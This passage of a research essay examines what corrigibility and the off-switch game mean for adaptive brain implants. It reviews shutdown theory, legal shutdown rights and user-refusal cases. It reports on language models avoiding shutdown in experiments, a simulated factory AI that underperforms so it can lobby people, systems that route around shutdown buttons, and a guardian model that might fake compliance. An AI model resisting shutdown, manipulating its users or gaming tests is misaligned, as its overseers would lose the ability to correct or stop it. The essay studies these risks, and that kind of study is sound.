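In the table, "gap" means that the rules discussed above do not settle the point.

| Jurisdiction | Who may order shutdown | Who must continue support | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A capable patient; a participant can also leave a trial, and a sponsor can end one | Nobody in general, unless they have made an enforceable promise | A lawsuit, which is weak without a direct promise or a physical injury |
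| European Union | The patient, under national law; the AI Act also requires a way for human overseers to stop a high-risk system | Gap: Article 10a requires notice, not continued supply | Regulators can act on a missing notice; Article 10a gives the user no claim to the device |
| England and Wales | A capable patient, including through a valid advance decision; otherwise doctors acting in the patient's best interests | Gap for manufacturers; doctors need not give treatment they consider inappropriate | A court can rule that unwanted treatment is unlawful |
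| Chile | Gap: the 2021 amendment does not mention shutdown | Gap: the amendment names no one | A constitutional claim, which has succeeded over brain data |
| China | Gap: Zhao and Lin find consent to removal unsettled | Gap: the guidelines give users no claim against a manufacturer | Ethics review of research; gap for ordinary patients |

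## What can corrigibility mean when the AI is partly the user?

Nothing in NeuroVista's seizure-warning implant prevented the company from shutting it down, but Rita Leggett, who used the device, objected because she wanted to keep it. AI safety researchers usually worry instead about systems that prevent people from turning them off. They developed the idea of corrigibility for machines that are separate from the people in charge of them, and it needs some changes before it fits an implant that its user depends on or regards as part of herself.

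### What a corrigible system does

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped. They call a system corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
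3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Their test case is a system that pursues its normal goal until somebody presses a button, after which it earns a reward for shutting down. The reward is hard to set because the system gains by keeping people away from the button if the reward is too small, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose, if the reward is too large. An obvious fix is to make a pressed and an unpressed button worth the same to the system.

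Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this repair fails. Heads is worth 10 to the system and tails is worth nothing, so it expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The system values a press at whatever it expects when the button isn't pressed. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the system's estimate rises to 10. An implant with this flaw might arrange to shut itself off on its patient's worst days, because those days would no longer lower its estimate.

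Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that, under stated conditions, an added safety layer can meet all the requirements Soares and colleagues set for the button. Holtman also mentions a system that meets these requirements but may still lobby the people around it for other reasons. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so a system can have one without the other.

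### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned the idea into a definition that researchers can test. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. H = 0 means that the person asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that it has shut down. U is how good the outcome is for the person, and U_off is how good it would be if the system shut down. I is the information the person has. P and E stand for probability and expected value, given the way the system behaves. In this slightly simplified notation, a system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

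- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks the system to shut down, it is certain to do so. The "do" means that this holds however the request came about, including in situations where the person would not normally have made it.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | I] < E[U_off | I], then H = 0. Whenever the person's information implies that stopping would be better, the person asks the system to stop. The system has to behave in a way that makes this certain, which rules out threatening or deceiving the person to avoid shutdown.
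- **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down does not leave the person below a neutral level, which the definition sets at zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions leaves the person at the neutral level or better on average. A vigilant person asks the system to stop if carrying on looks worse than stopping, and the system obeys. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had shut down, and caution ensures that shutdown itself is acceptable.

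The caution condition is meant to stop a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, which it could do while obeying every order and keeping its user fully informed. A stimulator that someone with Parkinson's disease has used for 11 years may be indispensable, because stopping it can cause a life-threatening withdrawal syndrome. It could fail the condition even though it became indispensable by working well.

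An implant fails if stopping it would leave the user below zero, and Carey and Everitt let the modeller choose what counts as zero. If zero is the user's present life, nearly every useful implant fails, including Casey Harrell's speech decoder. If zero is the life the user would have had without the implant, the decoder passes, because stopping it returns Harrell to using a head-controlled mouse. A stimulator still fails if stopping it would cause a rebound to a worse state than before surgery. The second baseline is more useful because it distinguishes devices that users would miss from devices that can leave them worse off than if they had never had them.

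The result also depends on what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that switching a system off directly can be dangerous, for instance when it runs an electricity network, and that it should ideally hand control back responsibly as it stops. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes a similar proviso that a corrigible system won't work against its operators when safe shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". For an adaptive stimulator, a safe procedure could be to return to a fixed level of current. If S = 0 means that the software stops adjusting while the current continues, the 11-year-old stimulator can pass.

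### A duty that depends on the circumstances

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) ties the duty to shut down to particular circumstances, called C. In C, a system should shut down on request and should not try to prevent such requests. It should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the usual rule that a system must never prompt people to shut it down, because a system about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage them. Likewise, an implant with a failing electrode should tell its user to have it checked.

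Thorstad's C covers only systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which no brain implant is likely to cause. But the same form of rule could suit medicine. For a Parkinson's stimulator, C might include any request from a patient who has decision-making capacity and understands the risks, and any request from a clinician who has a safe alternative ready. A helper's accidental press or a company's remote command would fall outside C, so the device would drop to a fixed level of stimulation and sound an alarm instead of cutting the current.

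Somebody still has to judge whether C holds. If the implant's own software does this, a mistake could disable the switch just when the user needs it, as could have happened with Maria's veto over NeuroGuard. A doctor or helper should therefore be able to determine whether C holds without relying on the device's assessment of the user.

### Four assumptions that an implant breaks

Few writers seem to have applied corrigibility to an AI that is inside the person who gives it orders. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, comes close by treating brain-signal decoders as an alignment problem, since a decoder can do well on its training task and still serve its user badly. Bindra says these decoders are "not strategic agents". Their corrigibility then depends on whether users, clinicians or regulators can detect and correct a failure before the interface acts on it.

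When Bindra added small, deliberately chosen disturbances to recordings of brain activity, a standard decoder's accuracy fell by 25.7%, yet a mathematical safety check still passed for all nine people tested. The check limited how far the decoder's output could move but did not test whether the output was right.

In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) consider more capable systems that interpret brain signals and act within milliseconds, too fast for the user to check or take back a decision. They want such systems to owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as a doctor or lawyer does. A separate "guardian" model would vet each action, and users could overrule the AI. They acknowledge that the guardian, also a trained model, might learn to appear compliant during tests.

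Both papers help show where the standard definitions of corrigibility don't apply. These definitions usually assume that the principal, the person or body whose instructions an AI is meant to follow, is separate from the system. In Carey and Everitt's model, the person's request goes straight to the AI. But if someone communicates through a speech decoder, their request has to pass through the decoder first. If the decoder turns "switch this off" into some other sentence, the system may obey every request it registers and still not do what its user asked.

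The models also tend to assume that **shutdown is harmless**, or at least that somebody has already made it safe. Soares and colleagues recognized how much depends on this assumption. They ask whether a system that has started constructing a building should stop its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep part of itself running for days to take the building down. Doctors face much the same choice between stopping a patient's stimulation at once and reducing it under supervision.

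The assumption that the principal's judgement is independent of the system is harder to repair. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their three conditions allow a system to influence a person's moods and preferences if it does enough good to compensate. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power. Nobody can simply forbid a depression implant from influencing its user's mood, because it treats depression by changing mood.

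Carey and Everitt call a system non-obstructive if, even after the user's wants change, the user is at least as well off as they would be with the system shut down. They prove that an obedient system and a vigilant user together guarantee this, but only for changes that leave the user vigilant. The guarantee does not cover the man whose stimulator made him indifferent to his gambling losses, because he was no longer vigilant.

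Finally, the definitions generally assume one principal. Soares and colleagues write about "the programmers" as if they all wanted the same thing. An implant involves a patient, a clinician and a manufacturer, and a trial adds a sponsor. If the patient says "keep going" and the sponsor says "stop", a rule that the device must obey doesn't specify whom it should obey. Holtman leaves open who may press the button and when, and warns that a system's owners may profit from behaviour that other people want to end.

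### The off-switch game, played with an implant

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

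Suppose the robot is an adaptive stimulator and the action is a change of setting. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The new setting is worth +5 to the user with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the device acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. If it defers to a user who can see what the setting is worth, she keeps the setting if it is good and switches off if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.

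Deferring therefore gains 2, the loss the user prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot with the same goals as the human never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if the action might be either good or bad. The table shows how the gain shrinks when the human is a patient with an implant.

| Version of the game | Acting alone | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
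|---|---|---|---|
| The user sees the value and can stop at no cost | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stopping costs the user 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stopping costs 8, but she can return to the last setting she accepted, worth 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stopping is free, but half the bad outcomes are hidden from her | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stopping is free, but she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If stopping means a loss of 8, a user with a bad setting has to choose between −5 and −8, so she keeps the setting. She still has an off button but never presses it, so her not pressing it gives the device no information about the setting. Any loss above 5 has this effect. A smaller loss does less damage. If it were 3, she would stop the bad settings, and deferring would yield 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

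Letting her return to the last setting she accepted restores the full value of 3, even though switching off is as harmful as before. In this example, a "back" button protects her better than an "off" button. Going back works only if the old setting still suits her, and a progressive disease can change that.

A different problem arises when stimulation makes a harmful change feel fine, because the user sees nothing wrong and lets it continue. If this happens with half the bad outcomes, deferring to her yields 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. Her choice is reasonable, since three-quarters of the settings that seem good to her are good. If every bad outcome were hidden, deferring to her would be worth no more than letting the device act alone.

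*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In one, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code is written for. If the AI always asks first, the best expected result is 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking, because a mistake with that code does little harm, the expected result rises to 1.75. So an AI with the same goals as a perfectly rational human can still do better by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

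This version resembles an implant more closely than the original game does, because the device can measure the user's brain activity and the user knows how she feels. Giving her more data might not make the device defer to her more, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which it was optimal for the AI to defer less to a better-informed human. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make the decision. Their model assumes that the human loses nothing by giving feedback, so it doesn't cover a patient who lacks information and would also suffer if she stopped the device.

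The last row of the table covers mistakes by the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. If the implant's user answers wrongly a fraction p of the time, whether the setting is good or bad, deferring to her yields 3 − 5p, which falls to 1 when p is 0.4. Above that error rate, a device whose only goal was her good would do better to ignore her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

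The calculation may be right for Maria, who tapped "block" during a seizure, but it is a dangerous rule to build into an implant, because the device would be estimating the reliability of the person who is supposed to correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when such a system is wrong about what its user values. In Carey's example, there is a 5% chance that a software error leads to a loss of 50, so the average loss is 2.5, more than the 2 that the person could gain at best. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should disobey.

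When Carey makes the system shut down automatically on request, whatever it calculates, the person's expected gain is 0.9. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole model of human values being right. In an implant, the "back" button could be such a module, provided the learning software cannot alter or avoid it. Some systems in Carey's examples do avoid the button, by taking a different route so that they never reach the point where it works.

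### Whom or what should the implant obey?

The simplest rule is that the implant should **obey its user**. This suits a capable person with a tremor stimulator, who can feel whether it helps and has to live with the side effects. It also fits a capable adult's legal right to refuse treatment. The gambler's case shows the rule's weakness, because an implant that followed his instructions perfectly would have let him keep gambling.

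An implant could instead **obey an outside overseer**, such as a clinician. This is closest to what Soares and colleagues had in mind, since their programmers stand outside the system and can see faults in it. A clinician could have noticed the gambling and turned the stimulation down. But Leggett's implant also met this standard, since her doctors could take it out even though she wanted to keep it. A sincere overseer can also disagree with the patient about what a good life is, as the Dutch psychiatrist did when he turned off the setting that made his patient happy.

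A third possibility is to **obey the user as they were at an agreed baseline**. This is a Ulysses contract built into the device, in which the instructions the patient gives while it is off, or at a setting everybody trusts, govern what happens later. It fits the case of the Dutch man with Parkinson's disease, who chose the psychiatric ward while his stimulation was off, and it could have protected the gambler's savings.

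A baseline rule fits Mr B. much worse. At his baseline he was anxious and preferred the Rolling Stones. An implant that followed this baseline might treat his new confidence and love of Johnny Cash as errors to correct. The rule also fails Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction test by design, since it is meant to overrule some changes of mind. That can be worthwhile to guard against a specific danger the patient foresaw, such as gambling, but not to preserve a person's tastes and outlook in general.

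The last option is to **keep the function running while the learning part can still be corrected**. Holtman argues that designers may not need to work out a perfectly safe shutdown in advance if the system quickly accepts authorised changes while it runs. A person with Parkinson's could keep a fixed level of stimulation while a clinician replaced a faulty adaptive program. Harrell's speech decoder, which tests each update before adopting it, already works similarly. This option corresponds to the "back" button in the off-switch game.

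This approach can fail when a patient gets an infection, because surgeons may have to remove the hardware even if the software works well. It also assumes that engineers can separate what the device does from what it has learnt. Leggett's warnings came from an algorithm tuned to her brain, so freezing the algorithm would have kept the red light working but might have made the warnings less accurate over time. For the Dutch man with Parkinson's, the problem was the device's basic function, which made him manic.

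The rule of keeping the function running still handles more of these cases than the other rules do, because most of the harm in them comes from losing a function, and most of the errors an AI adds are in the part that learns. But it doesn't settle who is authorised to make corrections. If Harrell and the research team disagreed about which version of the decoder was better, each could claim to be correcting it.

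### When the user refuses, is the AI resisting?

Suppose a clinician wants to switch off an implant that learns, and its user refuses. The clinician may see this as the failure that corrigibility should prevent, in which an AI keeps running although someone responsible for it wants it to stop. There are at least three possible explanations for the refusal. The user may value what the device does for her. The device may have altered her judgement as a side effect, as the gambler's did. Or its software may have learnt to act in ways that make her want to keep it, because it scored better when she did.

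Only the third is the kind of resistance that worries Soares and colleagues. Carey and Everitt observe that corrigibility is partly about what a system attempts, but their own definition covers only its behaviour and the consequences. A behavioural test is easier to run and could also detect the gambler's loss of concern. Detecting that loss would show that he needed protection, but not that his stimulator was trying to stay on.

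Leggett's refusal was almost certainly of the ordinary kind. Her device predicted seizures and lit a lamp, and her attachment to it didn't make its predictions more accurate. The approved adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's can't resist in this sense either, because it follows a threshold rule. The case of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o is less clear, because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and this training may have favoured whatever made users fond of the model. But people also grow fond of a café whose owner has worked hard to please them, and nobody would say that the owner had manipulated them into opposing its closure.

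The training record is the best place to start. If the device's score doesn't depend on the user's satisfaction, continued use or answers about shutdown, the software has had no obvious way to learn to resist being turned off. If it does, investigators have a reason to look further, but they haven't yet shown that anything went wrong.

If it is safe, the clinician could freeze the learning part of the software for a few weeks, keep the treatment at a fixed level, and then ask her again. If she still refuses for the same reasons, the software's recent adjustments are unlikely to be responsible. If she changes her mind, the device was probably influencing her, though possibly only as a side effect. Switching the implant off would be a worse test, because her illness could return and change her answer.

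**Worse treatment with no medical purpose** would be stronger evidence that an implant was resisting shutdown. Holtman simulated an AI that runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones, until people press a button to end petrol production. In some periods it builds nine cars instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button later. An implant that resisted shutdown might likewise give slightly worse treatment than it could when this affected the user's decision about shutting it down. Investigators could compare its records from before appointments about shutdown with those from before routine ones. They could also tell the software at random that a shutdown was or wasn't planned and see whether its output changed.

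Anyone investigating an AI that seems to resist shutdown should check the mundane explanations first. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all now superseded, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which showed that much of the apparent resistance had come from unclear instructions.

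A patient who refuses shutdown may also have misunderstood the offer, or may be refusing only part of it, such as another operation or a week of severe symptoms. The clinician could offer her a pause in the learning, a return to an earlier version, or a different device that does the same job. If she accepts one of these, she was probably defending the benefit rather than that particular AI. If she rejects them all, that is still only weak evidence of manipulation, because people become attached to objects that cannot influence them. Leggett might have turned down a substitute too, even though her device only warned her about seizures.
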